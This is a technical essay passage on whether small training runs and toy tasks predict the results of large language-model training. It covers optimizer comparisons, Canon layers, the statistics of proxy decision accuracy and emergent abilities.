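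Many earlier papers had claimed that other optimizers were about twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that some had used a poorly tuned baseline. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

Even that advantage shrank as the models grew. The best optimizers, including Muon, had a speedup of about 1.4 in models with 130 million parameters, about 1.3 in somewhat larger ones, and 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored better on benchmarks. After the longest training, it averaged 66.98% across ten benchmarks, and AdamW averaged 67.15%.

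The team then fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would have a higher loss than AdamW in a model with 7 billion parameters. If the prediction is right, Muon is like option X in the invented example, which won every small run but lost at the target size. But the team didn't train a model that large, and the predicted difference is small.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the speedup shrinks as models grow. When the researchers used a set of rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for wider models, Muon and two related optimizers kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper attributes the apparent decline to settings that become less suitable as the model grows.

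That explanation could apply to the optimizer study. For their largest models, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the best settings from smaller ones. They checked the method with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, where the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they describe no such search for Muon. By the Chinchilla formula, the difference between speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 at this size corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.02 to 0.03. If Muon's extrapolated settings raised its loss by 0.003, that would not explain the decline in speedup, but an error ten times larger would. The decline is plausible but not established, and the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters is even weaker evidence.

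The study also found that the speedups shrank with model size but grew with the amount of text per parameter, and that Muon, the fastest optimizer with little text per parameter, fell behind the optimizer Soap with a lot. More compute can therefore raise or lower an optimizer's advantage, depending on whether it goes to more text or a larger model. Testers should fit curves to small runs that use the ratio of text to parameters planned for the large run. Otherwise, their extrapolation may be wrong.

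The ranking of two optimizers can also reverse during training as the learning rate falls, so testers can't save compute by treating the early part of a long run as a small experiment. This shortcut seems safer for data recipes, since Magnusson and colleagues found that decisions based on unfinished runs were as good as those based on finished runs with the same compute.

### A preference for ideas that pay off early

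Suppose researchers extract many concepts and keep those that predict the winners of small runs. Two ideas may work equally well at the target scale, even though one helps from the start and the other only later. The screening will keep concepts that favour the first idea and reject those that favour the second. After enough screening, the remaining concepts will tend to describe what helps early, regardless of their wording.

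The invented concept about duplicate text is vulnerable to this. Suppose the loose version of a collection contains 100 billion tokens and the strict version 40 billion. At 100 tokens per parameter, a model with 150 million parameters reads 15 billion tokens, so neither version runs out. A model with 1 billion parameters reads 100 billion tokens and must go through the strict version two and a half times. The small runs show the benefit of removing duplicates but not the harm of having less text. Fitting curves to them would not help, because none of them is affected by the shortage.

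Testers can restore the repetition by shrinking the collections along with the model. With 15% of each version, the strict text would have 6 billion tokens, and the small model would read it two and a half times, as the large one would. They would have to sample whole groups of near-copies, because a random sample of pages would separate most copies from one another and remove the problem that strict deduplication is meant to solve.

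For any concept, testers can record how the compute-equivalent gain changes with size, as well as which option wins. The trend for one pair is noisy, but a concept predicts the winner in many pairs, so testers can average the trend across them. If the predicted winners' advantage falls steadily as size increases, the concept may hold only for small models, even if it has been right at every size so far. A steady or growing advantage is better evidence that the concept will hold for large models, but this still assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest run.

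Famous reversals would make poor test cases. An outcome predictor's training data almost certainly included the facts that Transformers replaced LSTMs and that Chinchilla corrected the earlier scaling rule, so a concept that gets these cases right may reflect memorized outcomes. Testers need new pairs, trained at several sizes, whose results could not have been in the predictor's training data.

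## Testing a concept in toy settings

A toy setting is an artificial task or tiny model that researchers build to isolate one mechanism. Unlike a small training run, which uses the same kind of text and network as the large run, a toy setting need not resemble the large run at all. Toy settings suit concepts that include a reason why an idea works, because they can show whether the claimed cause works. But they are a poor guide to how much the mechanism matters elsewhere, because the size of the effect depends on how the researchers built the task.

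The concept about duplicate text is based on the idea that a model learns little from rereading a page. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) describes an earlier toy experiment in which a model often could not answer questions about a fact it had read 100 times in the same words, but could when the fact came in varied wordings. This result supports deleting exact copies. It also suggests that reworded copies are useful, so a rule strict enough to delete them could do harm. Testers would still need training runs on real text to learn which effect is larger.

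### Six small tasks and 500 language models

Researchers who design network architectures rely on toy tasks more than most researchers do. A Transformer uses attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. Recurrent designs update a fixed-size memory at each token, which takes less computation on long texts but can lose details. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) used toy tasks to try to predict which designs would make the best language models.

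Three of the six tasks test whether a network can recall pairs of symbols from earlier in a sequence. One presents the pairs plainly, another uses several symbols per item, and the third mixes the pairs with noise. In the other three tasks, the network copies selected symbols, compresses a sequence into a single vector, or memorises a fixed set of pairs. The team trained 21 designs with only four layers each, and each run took minutes. They varied the difficulty, tuned the learning rate for each design, and gave all designs without attention a memory of 4,096 numbers. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

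The toy scores agreed well with the large runs within one family of designs. Poli and colleagues took Hyena, a design based on long convolutions, and improved it step by step, for example by adding some attention layers. Versions with higher average toy scores also had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at every compute budget tested. A second check, on the recurrent design Mamba, compared only the original with one hybrid, and the toy scores ranked the two correctly. The agreement was noisier across families.

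The memorisation task had no detectable relation to perplexity, perhaps because all the designs scored about the same on it. The ranking of the language models also changed when they read text as single bytes instead of pieces of words. One set of toy scores cannot match both rankings, so researchers need to state what kind of data a toy result is supposed to cover. The team also used toy scores to choose which designs went on to the expensive runs, so it may have wrongly rejected some designs without testing them there. Researchers still use the suite to rank new designs, as in *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026).

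### Canon layers, from toys to 8 billion parameters

A year later, Allen-Zhu (2025), part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, argued that simple recall is too easy to separate good network designs from bad ones, and used five harder tasks. In one, the network reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item a given number of links from a starting item, without writing down the intermediate steps. The other four test whether the network can trace everything an item depends on, store facts from invented biographies, do arithmetic without writing down intermediate steps, and produce sentences that follow an artificial grammar. Most of the networks had 8 or 12 layers, and the largest had about 100 million parameters.

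These tasks supported a small new component, the Canon layer, which mixes each token's vector *h* with those of the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃.

The weights w₀ to w₃ are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. On one version of the linking task, Transformers without Canon layers had almost no accuracy at four links, while Transformers with Canon layers had over 50% accuracy at eight links.

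The benefit was hard to see in ordinary language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores on common benchmarks varied by 1 to 4 points between seeds, and most differences between designs were no larger. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the toy result did not carry over. In the 2026 follow-up, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least 1 trillion tokens each. These models included three recurrent designs: gated linear attention (GLA), which has the simplest memory; Gated DeltaNet, which also corrects existing memory contents; and Mamba2.

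| Finding in the toy tasks | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Held: the average of 13 benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet | Held: the averages were within 0.3 points at every size |
| Adding Canon layers never hurts | Did not always hold: for example, Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters lost 2.3 points on MMLU, and GLA with 8 billion lost 2.6 points on BabiLong, a noisy test with questions about facts hidden in irrelevant text |
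| Recurrent designs recall earlier text less reliably than Transformers | Held at every size |
| Recurrent designs are worse at following several links | Unclear: almost every model was close to guessing |

The toy experiments mostly predicted the direction of the effects, but they could not have predicted the size of the gains. Canon layers let toy Transformers follow two to four times as many links, but raised the benchmark average of large Transformers by only about a point. On MMLU, the largest Transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the final score of the one without them. The large Transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence, so these gains come from a combination of changes.

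For the last row, Allen-Zhu gave each model three people's birth years and three statements, each matching another person's birth year to that of one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. A random guess among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly beat that, at about 50%.

Allen-Zhu concludes that the large runs cannot yet measure this skill and that toy experiments are better for comparing designs on it. That is reasonable when every model is near chance. But if testers count agreement as support for the toy and blame the large run for any disagreement, no result can show that the toy is wrong. They can avoid this by naming in advance a large experiment that could detect the difference. Here they might mix two-step questions into the large models' training text and check whether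 Transformers learn them faster.

### When a toy result carries over

A toy result can hold in a large model only if the large model also uses the mechanism. Toy data can provide unlimited practice at one skill, but ordinary text may contain too few examples for a large model to learn it, as seems to have happened with two-step questions. To check, testers can rewrite the toy task in plain language and give it to the trained large model. If the model succeeds, they can then remove the component thought to be responsible. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba2's built-in short convolution, which resembles a Canon layer, Mamba2's scores fell to about the level of basic GLA in both the toy experiments and the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

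Another mechanism in the large model may also outweigh the one tested in the toy setting, or make it redundant. For example, a concept might say that a recurrent memory should correct what it already stores, as Gated DeltaNet's does. In the large models without Canon layers, an improved Gated DeltaNet beat an improved GLA by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. With Canon layers in both, Gated DeltaNet ranged from 0.2 points ahead to 0.3 behind. The correction may therefore have helped mainly by bringing in information from neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers supply directly. Testers can find such overlaps by training four models: one with neither mechanism, one with each alone, and one with both.

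The toy is also weaker evidence if its designer already knew the answer, because a designer can adjust the tasks until they produce that answer. Publication dates offer a partial check. Allen-Zhu posted the first toy results on 2 May 2025 and released the large Transformers on 23 July, which fits the claim that the toys came first. The toy results for Gated DeltaNet appeared only in a later version, and the current text also cites large models in which GLA matches Gated DeltaNet, so the public record isn't enough to tell which of those results came first.

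Even an honest account of a prediction can change once the results are known. The 2025 paper states that Gated DeltaNet benefits least from Canon layers. In the large models, Mamba2 had the smallest improvement in training loss at every size. The 2026 summary of the toy findings also puts Mamba2 last. The toy scores may support either order, depending on which tasks and baselines one counts. The summary also reports that the order held at every size, but at 3 billion parameters Mamba2 gained 1.2 points on the benchmark average and Gated DeltaNet gained only 0.5.

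Testers should therefore fix the tasks, the scoring and the predicted order before anyone trains the large models. They can also use tasks someone else designed. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared set because studies choose, word and score their toy tasks so differently that their results are hard to compare. Testers also need to compare designs that are too new for the outcome predictor to have read about.

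### An example: exact recall of earlier text

Suppose researchers extract the concept "designs that recall earlier text more exactly make better language models" and use it to predict that a new recurrent design, X, will make a better model than an older one, Y. The prediction depends on two claims, that X recalls earlier text more exactly than Y and that more exact recall improves the model. A toy experiment can test only the first claim.

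Associative recall is a suitable task. The network reads pairs such as *a–b*, *d–e* and *f–g*, then sees *a* again and must output *b*. The pairing changes in every sequence, so the network cannot answer from its weights. The basic version that Poli and colleagues used has eight possible answers, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. It asks for several values per sequence. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that this separates attention from recurrent designs more clearly than asking for one.

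For a nearby negative, testers can keep the same format but never change the pairing, and leave the answers out of the input, so the network has to store the pairs in its weights. If X beats Y by as much on this task as on the original, X probably learns faster in general and has no special advantage in recall.

X and Y also need equal memory, the same number of layers and separately tuned learning rates. In a variant of the task in *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), most recurrent designs came close to solving it with one layer once their memory was large enough, while a Transformer needed two. The usual explanation is that the Transformer's first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second looks up the key. Comparing one-layer networks would therefore make Transformers look bad at recall, even though they recall best in large models.

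*Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) criticises this kind of task as easy to solve and a limited guide to performance at scale. Testers should raise the difficulty until neither design scores close to 100% or to chance, because a tie at either extreme cannot refute a predicted difference between them. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the recall task ranges from 4 to 128 stored items, with 256 fresh questions at each level. With that many questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Adding questions takes almost no compute, but it does not remove the variation between random seeds, so testers also need to train each design several times.

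If X passes, testers train larger language models of both designs and measure recall in ordinary language. In Allen-Zhu's version of this test, the prompt contains five people's birth years, separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model has to recall one of them. The target score should be something other than recall, such as a benchmark average.

| Result | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|
| X recalls no better than Y in the toy | X has better recall |
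| X's lead is as large when the pairing never changes | X's advantage is specific to recall |
| X wins in the toy but not on birth years | The advantage carries over to ordinary text |
| X wins on birth years but not on the target score | Better recall improves that score |
| X keeps its lead on the target score after testers remove its recall mechanism | Recall explains the lead |

Existing evidence counts against the broad form of the concept. Among Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, the Transformers answered more than 97% of the birth-year questions correctly with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, while the best recurrent model answered 68.2%. Yet with Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet averaged 68.0 and 68.2 on the 13 benchmarks, compared with 67.7 for the Transformer. The Transformer did better on tests that mostly supply the answer in a passage, scoring 64.8 compared with 62.1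 for the best recurrent model.

Narrowing the concept to "designs with more exact recall do better when the answer is in the prompt" would make it nearly true by definition. A more useful version would specify a task that is not itself a recall test, such as editing a long program.

The benchmark average is not fully conclusive either, because the designs differ in more than recall. In the toy tasks, recurrent networks with Canon layers stored about 40% more facts per parameter than Transformers, and that advantage could hide a real benefit from recall. A cleaner test would train one recurrent design with several memory sizes and keep everything else as similar as possible. If recall improved with memory but the benchmark average did not, the concept would not hold for that average.

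## What a passed small-scale test says about full-scale results

Suppose researchers test the concept about duplicate text on 300 pairs of small models, each pair trained on a strict and a loose version of one collection. The strict version wins 210 times, so the concept passes with a score of 70%. But the researchers want to know how often the strict version would win with large models, which also depends on how often small and large runs agree. The concept agrees with the small runs in a share *a* of pairs, here 0.7. The small runs agree with the large ones in a share *b*, called their decision accuracy, which was about 0.8 in DataDecide. The unknown is *c*, the share of pairs in which the concept agrees with the large runs.

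### Combining the two links

Each pair has only two possible winners. The concept is therefore right about a large run if it agrees with a small run that is right, or if it disagrees with a small run that is wrong. If the small runs are wrong equally often whether or not the concept agrees with them,

*c* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The same formula can be written as

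2*c* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Each bracket is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, so the formula multiplies the two links' advantages over guessing. Here that gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If *b* is 0.5, even a high score for the concept on small runs carries no information about large ones. This can happen for some goals and not others. Magnusson and colleagues found that SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, was hard to predict from models of any size they tried.

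The figure of 0.62 depends on which pairs the small runs get wrong. With *b* at 0.8, the order of the two versions reverses between small and large models in 60 of the 300 pairs. If the strict versions run short of text in the large runs, all 60 reversals could go from strict to loose. The strict version's wins would then fall from 210 to 150, and the concept would be right half the time, no better than guessing. If rereading duplicates does more harm in large models, all 60 could instead go from loose to strict, which would raise the strict version's wins to 270, or 90%. The concept's score on small runs and the small runs' decision accuracy are the same in both cases.

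A concept that always favours the same kind of change is especially vulnerable to this, because one cause can reverse many of its pairs in the same direction. In general, when *a* and *b* are both above 0.5, *c* can be anything from *a* + *b* − 1 to 1 − |*a* − *b*|. The concept is guaranteed to beat guessing on large runs only if *a* and *b* add up to more than 1.5. Here they add up to exactly 1.5, so the concept can pass its test and still do no better than guessing at full scale. If it had scored 60% on the small runs, it could be right on as few as 40% of the large ones.

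More small runs would not settle the value of *c*. With 300 independent pairs, a 95% interval for *a* runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. Under the formula, that range moves *c* by only 6 percentage points, from 0.59 to 0.65, whereas *c* could vary by 40 points depending on where the reversals fall.

Even the assumption of random errors can mean two different things. The figure of 0.62 treats the concept as a rule about small runs, with random reversals on the way to large ones. But the concept may be a rule about large runs, which small runs reflect with random errors. That was the assumption behind the earlier estimate that a concept with 60% accuracy at the target size would match 56% of small-scale results. With a score of 70% on the small runs, it gives

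0.7 = 0.8*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*), so *c* ≈ 0.83.

| Assumption | Right where concept and small run agree (210 pairs) | Right where they disagree (90 pairs) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reversal goes against the concept | 150 | 0 | 150 (50%) |
| The concept describes small runs, and reversals are random | 168 | 18 | 186 (62%) |
| The concept describes large runs, and small runs err at random | 200 | 50 | 250 (83%) |
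| Every reversal favours the concept | 210 | 60 | 270 (90%) |

Medical researchers know this problem from surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumour growth that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters because they are quicker or easier to obtain. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. The drug won approval because such heartbeats were associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can arise when a treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, much as a shortage of text would affect large runs without showing up in small ones. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) adds that a surrogate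 is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when a trial compares blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, DataDecide's 80% applies to data recipes, and testing a concept about optimizers requires measuring *b* again. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use past trials to estimate the chance that a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome will point the same way in a new trial, which is close to what *b* measures. Even when the two are strongly correlated, some risk of opposite effects remains if the effects are small, as they are likely to be when comparing two versions of one text collection.

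### Where to spend a few large runs

Testing the concept at large scale requires training a model on each of the two recipes being compared, even when a team can do only a few large runs. If the team trains only on the recipe the concept favours, a good result doesn't confirm the choice, because nobody has seen what the rejected recipe would have produced. Magnusson and colleagues criticise earlier work on data selection for validating its choices this way.

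The most useful pairs are those on which the concept and the small run disagree. When they agree, the large run will prove both right or both wrong, so it can't show which is the better guide. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the concept is right in a share *d* of the disagreements, then

*c* = *b* + (1 − *a*)(2*d* − 1).

If *d* is above 0.5, the concept is more accurate than the small runs, and people should follow it where the two conflict. In the example, the concept would be right in about 20% of the 90 disagreements if it describes small runs and the reversals are random, and in about 56% if it describes large runs and the small runs' errors are random.

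These two figures differ enough that a modest number of large runs can usually distinguish them. Among 20 disagreements, we would expect about four correct predictions in the first case and eleven in the second. If testers choose the second case whenever at least eight of the concept's predictions are correct, they will be wrong about 3% of the time when the first case is true and 5% when the second is. With ten disagreements and a cut-off of four, each error rate is roughly 10%. Testers who chose pairs at random would need about 67 pairs to get 20 disagreements.

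Twenty pairs still require 40 large runs. Reusing a recipe in several pairs reduces that number, but the results are then no longer independent. Showing that the concept beats the small runs takes far more evidence. Telling 56% from 50% would take more than 600 disagreements at the error rates used earlier. A few large runs can therefore show that a concept describes more than just small models, but usually not that it is a better guide than they are.

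A concept that describes large runs is valuable even without that proof. In the example, when the concept and the small runs pick the same winner, that winner would also win the large run in 200 of 210 cases, or 95%, compared with 80% for the small runs alone. If the concept describes only small runs, the figure stays at 80% even when the two agree.

Large runs only on pairs where the concept and the small experiments disagree can't show how accurate either is overall. If the concept is right about half of these pairs, both may be good guides, or both may be guessing. Unless testers already know *b* for this kind of change, they also need large runs on some pairs where the two agree. Suppose the two agree on 70% of all pairs. In large runs, the agreed winner wins in 16 of 20 pairs where they agree, and the concept is right about 4 of 20 pairs where they disagree. Weighting these results by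 how common each kind of pair is gives *c* = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.07.

Near ties, which will be common among the disagreements, are another problem. When two recipes are almost equally good, chance largely decides which one wins the small run and which one wins the large run. If a third of the disagreements are near ties, a concept that would otherwise be right about 20% of the time will be right about 30% of the time, and so look better than it is. Testers can avoid most of this by applying their tie threshold to the small runs. They should then choose at random from the remaining disagreements, because someone who believes in the concept could easily pick the ones where it seems likely to be right.

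### The distance to the largest runs

Every calculation so far uses *b* = 0.8, which Magnusson and colleagues measured over a narrow range of compute. Their 1-billion-parameter models used about 44 times as much compute as their 150-million-parameter models, or 52 times based on the exact parameter counts rather than the rounded ones in the models' names.

A training run at the target size of 1 billion parameters takes about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, has estimated that Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, or about 700,000 times as many. On a logarithmic scale of operations, the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is only about a fifth of the way from the small models to Grok 4.

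No published study appears to have measured *b* over the rest of that distance. That would require training many pairs of enormous models, including the worse model in each pair. Khaddaj and colleagues' results don't provide this measurement, because their largest model had only 760 million parameters and they measured how strongly losses correlate, not how many pairs come out in the right order.

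As a rough calculation, suppose each 44-fold increase in compute reverses one pair in five at random. Each increase then multiplies the advantage over guessing by 0.6. Going from 150 million parameters to Grok 4 takes about 4.6 such increases, which reduces the advantage to about 0.10, so *b* is 0.55. The concept that scored 70% on small runs would then be right about 52% of the time at full scale.

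The true figure could easily be higher, because some of the apparent reversals in DataDecide are seed noise, which doesn't build up with distance. It could also be lower for a particular concept, because reversals with a common cause, such as a growing shortage of text, all push in the same direction, whereas random reversals partly cancel out over several steps.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that improved algorithms have reduced the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates would compound to factors of about 8 and 98. If the estimate is right, it is indirect evidence that small runs have greatly understated the value of some past methods. But a small run that understates a gain still shows that the method helps, so the estimate doesn't show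 how often the better of two options changes with scale.

Cunningham and colleagues also say that public figures for the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce and uncertain, so even the size of the gap is hard to state for the newest models. They ask AI companies to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. The companies probably have much of the evidence already. According to another estimate they cite, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Those experiments presumably include many pairs of models at sizes between DataDecide's and the largest.

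Researchers without such records can test the concept at one larger size by going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. At the same ratio of text to parameters, each larger run takes about 3 × 10²² operations, more than 40 times as much compute as a smaller one. If the concept's predictions hold up as well across this step as across the previous one, it is more plausible that they will hold at larger sizes. Training Grok 4 still took about 17,000 times as much compute as one of these larger runs, so any claim for the concept should state the largest size at which it was tested.

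### Concepts chosen by small runs

The discussion so far covers concepts that existed before researchers tested them in small runs. When researchers instead use small runs to choose among many concepts, those runs' bias towards ideas that show benefits early can determine which concept they keep.

Suppose the rule "prefer text that models learn quickly" picks the winner in 75% of pairs of small runs and 65% of pairs of large ones, while "prefer text with more varied content" picks it in 65% of small pairs and 75% of large ones. Researchers want the second rule, but the first will usually score higher in a test on small runs. If the rules' errors are unrelated, the first comes out ahead about 86% of the time with 50 pairs of small runs and more than 99% of the time with 300, so adding small runs makes the wrong choice more likely. Testing the rules on new pairs of small runs doesn't help either,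 because that guards only against a lucky score, and the first rule really is better on small runs.

When *b* is 0.8, a rule that is right about every large run will agree with only 80% of the small ones, while a rule that copies the small runs will score 100% on them and be right about only 80% of the large ones. Any rule that scores above 80% on the small runs must therefore share some of their mistakes, and strong selection on small runs favors rules that do. Such a rule still has some value. If *a* is 0.95, *c* must lie between 0.75 and 0.85, so the rule is about as reliable as the small runs.

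This can also happen unintentionally. A predictor trained mostly on small experiments may already contain such rules, and researchers can fit a concept to small runs by rewording it after each failure. For example, they might change "stricter removal of duplicates helps" to "stricter removal helps, except for computer code", and then to "stricter removal helps, except for code and news". Each exception makes the concept fit the small runs better, but the results that prompted the exception can no longer be used to test the reworded concept.

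For these concepts, even 62% may be too optimistic, because it was calculated on the assumption that the reversals are unrelated to the concept. In the running example, this means that the concept's prediction matches the small run in 42 of the 60 pairs that reverse. If fitting raised that number to 54 while the concept's overall score on small runs stayed at 70%, the concept would be right about only 54% of the large runs.

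The main safeguard is to keep some large-run results out of the selection and use them only for the final test. Researchers should also carry several concepts forward from the small runs, since the highest-scoring one may just be the best description of small models. But choosing among these concepts with large runs is expensive. For example, the two invented rules would give different answers on about 43% of pairs, and the better rule would be right on about 62% of those. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 140 pairs of large runs.

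A check that takes less compute is to give the outcome predictor the same proposals twice, once described as changes to a model with 150 million parameters and once as changes to a model with 100 billion. If the forecasts and the concept's influence on them hardly change, the predictor either predicts that size doesn't matter or ignores the stated size. Either way, the concept contains no information about which effects reverse at the larger scale. If either changes noticeably, researchers can extract the concept from the forecasts for the larger model, though those forecasts may be inaccurate if the predictor was trained on few results at that scale.

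### Whether a good proxy makes the concept unnecessary

Researchers comparing a single pair of recipes have little use for a concept that is right 62% of the time if their small runs are right 80% of the time. They should run the small models and follow the result, unless the concept has been the better guide in earlier cases where the two disagreed.

Small-scale testing requires running every idea, and running all the proposals that Lin and colleagues needed to score would have cost millions of dollars. Scoring a proposal with a concept takes only one pass of the proposal's description through the predictor, so researchers can screen far more ideas than they could run.

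Suppose there are 10,000 proposed recipes and a budget for 100 small runs. If the recipes' true quality follows a bell curve, we can convert each share of correctly ordered pairs, *p*, into a correlation with quality:

*r* = sin(π(*p* − ½)).

This gives 0.81 for the small runs and 0.37 for the concept. If researchers run 100 recipes at random and keep the best, the recipe they keep will on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If they instead run the 100 recipes that the concept ranks highest, it will be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. They would need about 2,300 small runs to do as well without the concept. A concept that is unreliable for comparing any one pair of recipes can therefore cut the number of runs by more than 90%. It can do this even if it describes only small models, because researchers still use the small runs to make the final choice.

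The saving depends on the concept being as accurate among the best proposed recipes as among all of them, which may not be true. The recipes it ranks highest will include the ones it overrates most, and if researchers run only those, they will miss good recipes it ranked low. They can check for both problems by using perhaps 20 of the 100 runs on recipes chosen at random. If those do as well on average as the top-ranked ones, the concept is not saving any runs.

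## Abilities and failures that appear only in larger models

Suppose researchers extract the concept "worked solutions in the training text improve multi-step arithmetic". They train 200 pairs of small models, adding worked solutions to one model's training text in each pair, and give every model an arithmetic test with four options per question. If the models are too small to solve any problems, they all guess and score about 25%. On a test of 1,000 questions, two guessing models will usually differ by one or two percentage points, so one model in nearly every pair will score higher by chance.

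The decision accuracy of these small runs is 50%, so a concept will match about half of their results even if it is right about every large run. The experiment therefore can't provide evidence for or against the concept, which remains untested. Researchers who count 100 correct predictions out of 200 could easily mistake that for evidence that the concept is false.

This floor problem affects any ability on which small models score near chance and larger models score well above it. Researchers call such abilities emergent and have disputed since 2022 how common they are and what causes them.

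### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. It also includes techniques that help only large models, such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

| Ability or technique | Model in which it appeared | Training compute (operations) |
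|---|---|---|
| Writing out the steps of eight-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain of thought on mathematics word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

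Only the first of these appeared with less compute than a DataDecide target run, which took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. But the thresholds can change, and Wei and colleagues note that better data can make an ability appear in a smaller model.

The last row of the table shows how a chance-level score can mislead researchers. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might have caused this, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Two years later, PaLM scored well above chance without that change. GPT-3 may have failed because it was too small, even though its result had seemed to support a concept about network design.

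Experiments on small models can also produce a clear but wrong result. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only models trained with about 10²³ operations. Another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions, so the technique does not always require large models. But anyone who had tested it only on small models of the first design would have rejected it.

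Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. A common metric, exact match, gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

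| Tokens right | Ten-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a jump. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets 60% of tokens right would score zero more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, but the GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jumps became gradual improvements when the team counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With enough test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The team also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those claims relied on exact match or multiple-choice grading, which also gives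 no partial credit.

If scoring explained every jump, testers could easily fix the floor problem by rescoring the same answers for token accuracy. Suppose worked solutions raise a small model's token accuracy from 60% to 63%. On 1,000 ten-token answers, exact match rises from 0.6% to 1.0%, which is only about one standard error. The rise in token accuracy is more than four standard errors, so testers could see the benefit.

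But some jumps remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the training loss and task scores of more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same body of text. Scores improved from the start on eight of twelve tasks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On MMLU and C-Eval, the paper also measured the probability of the correct answer, which likewise began to rise only after the loss fell below a threshold.

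The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities so that lower is better, improved even above the threshold. But it can improve without the model getting any better at picking the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither does better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear when measured with the Brier score, but part of that smooth improvement may have come from small models becoming less confident in wrong guesses.

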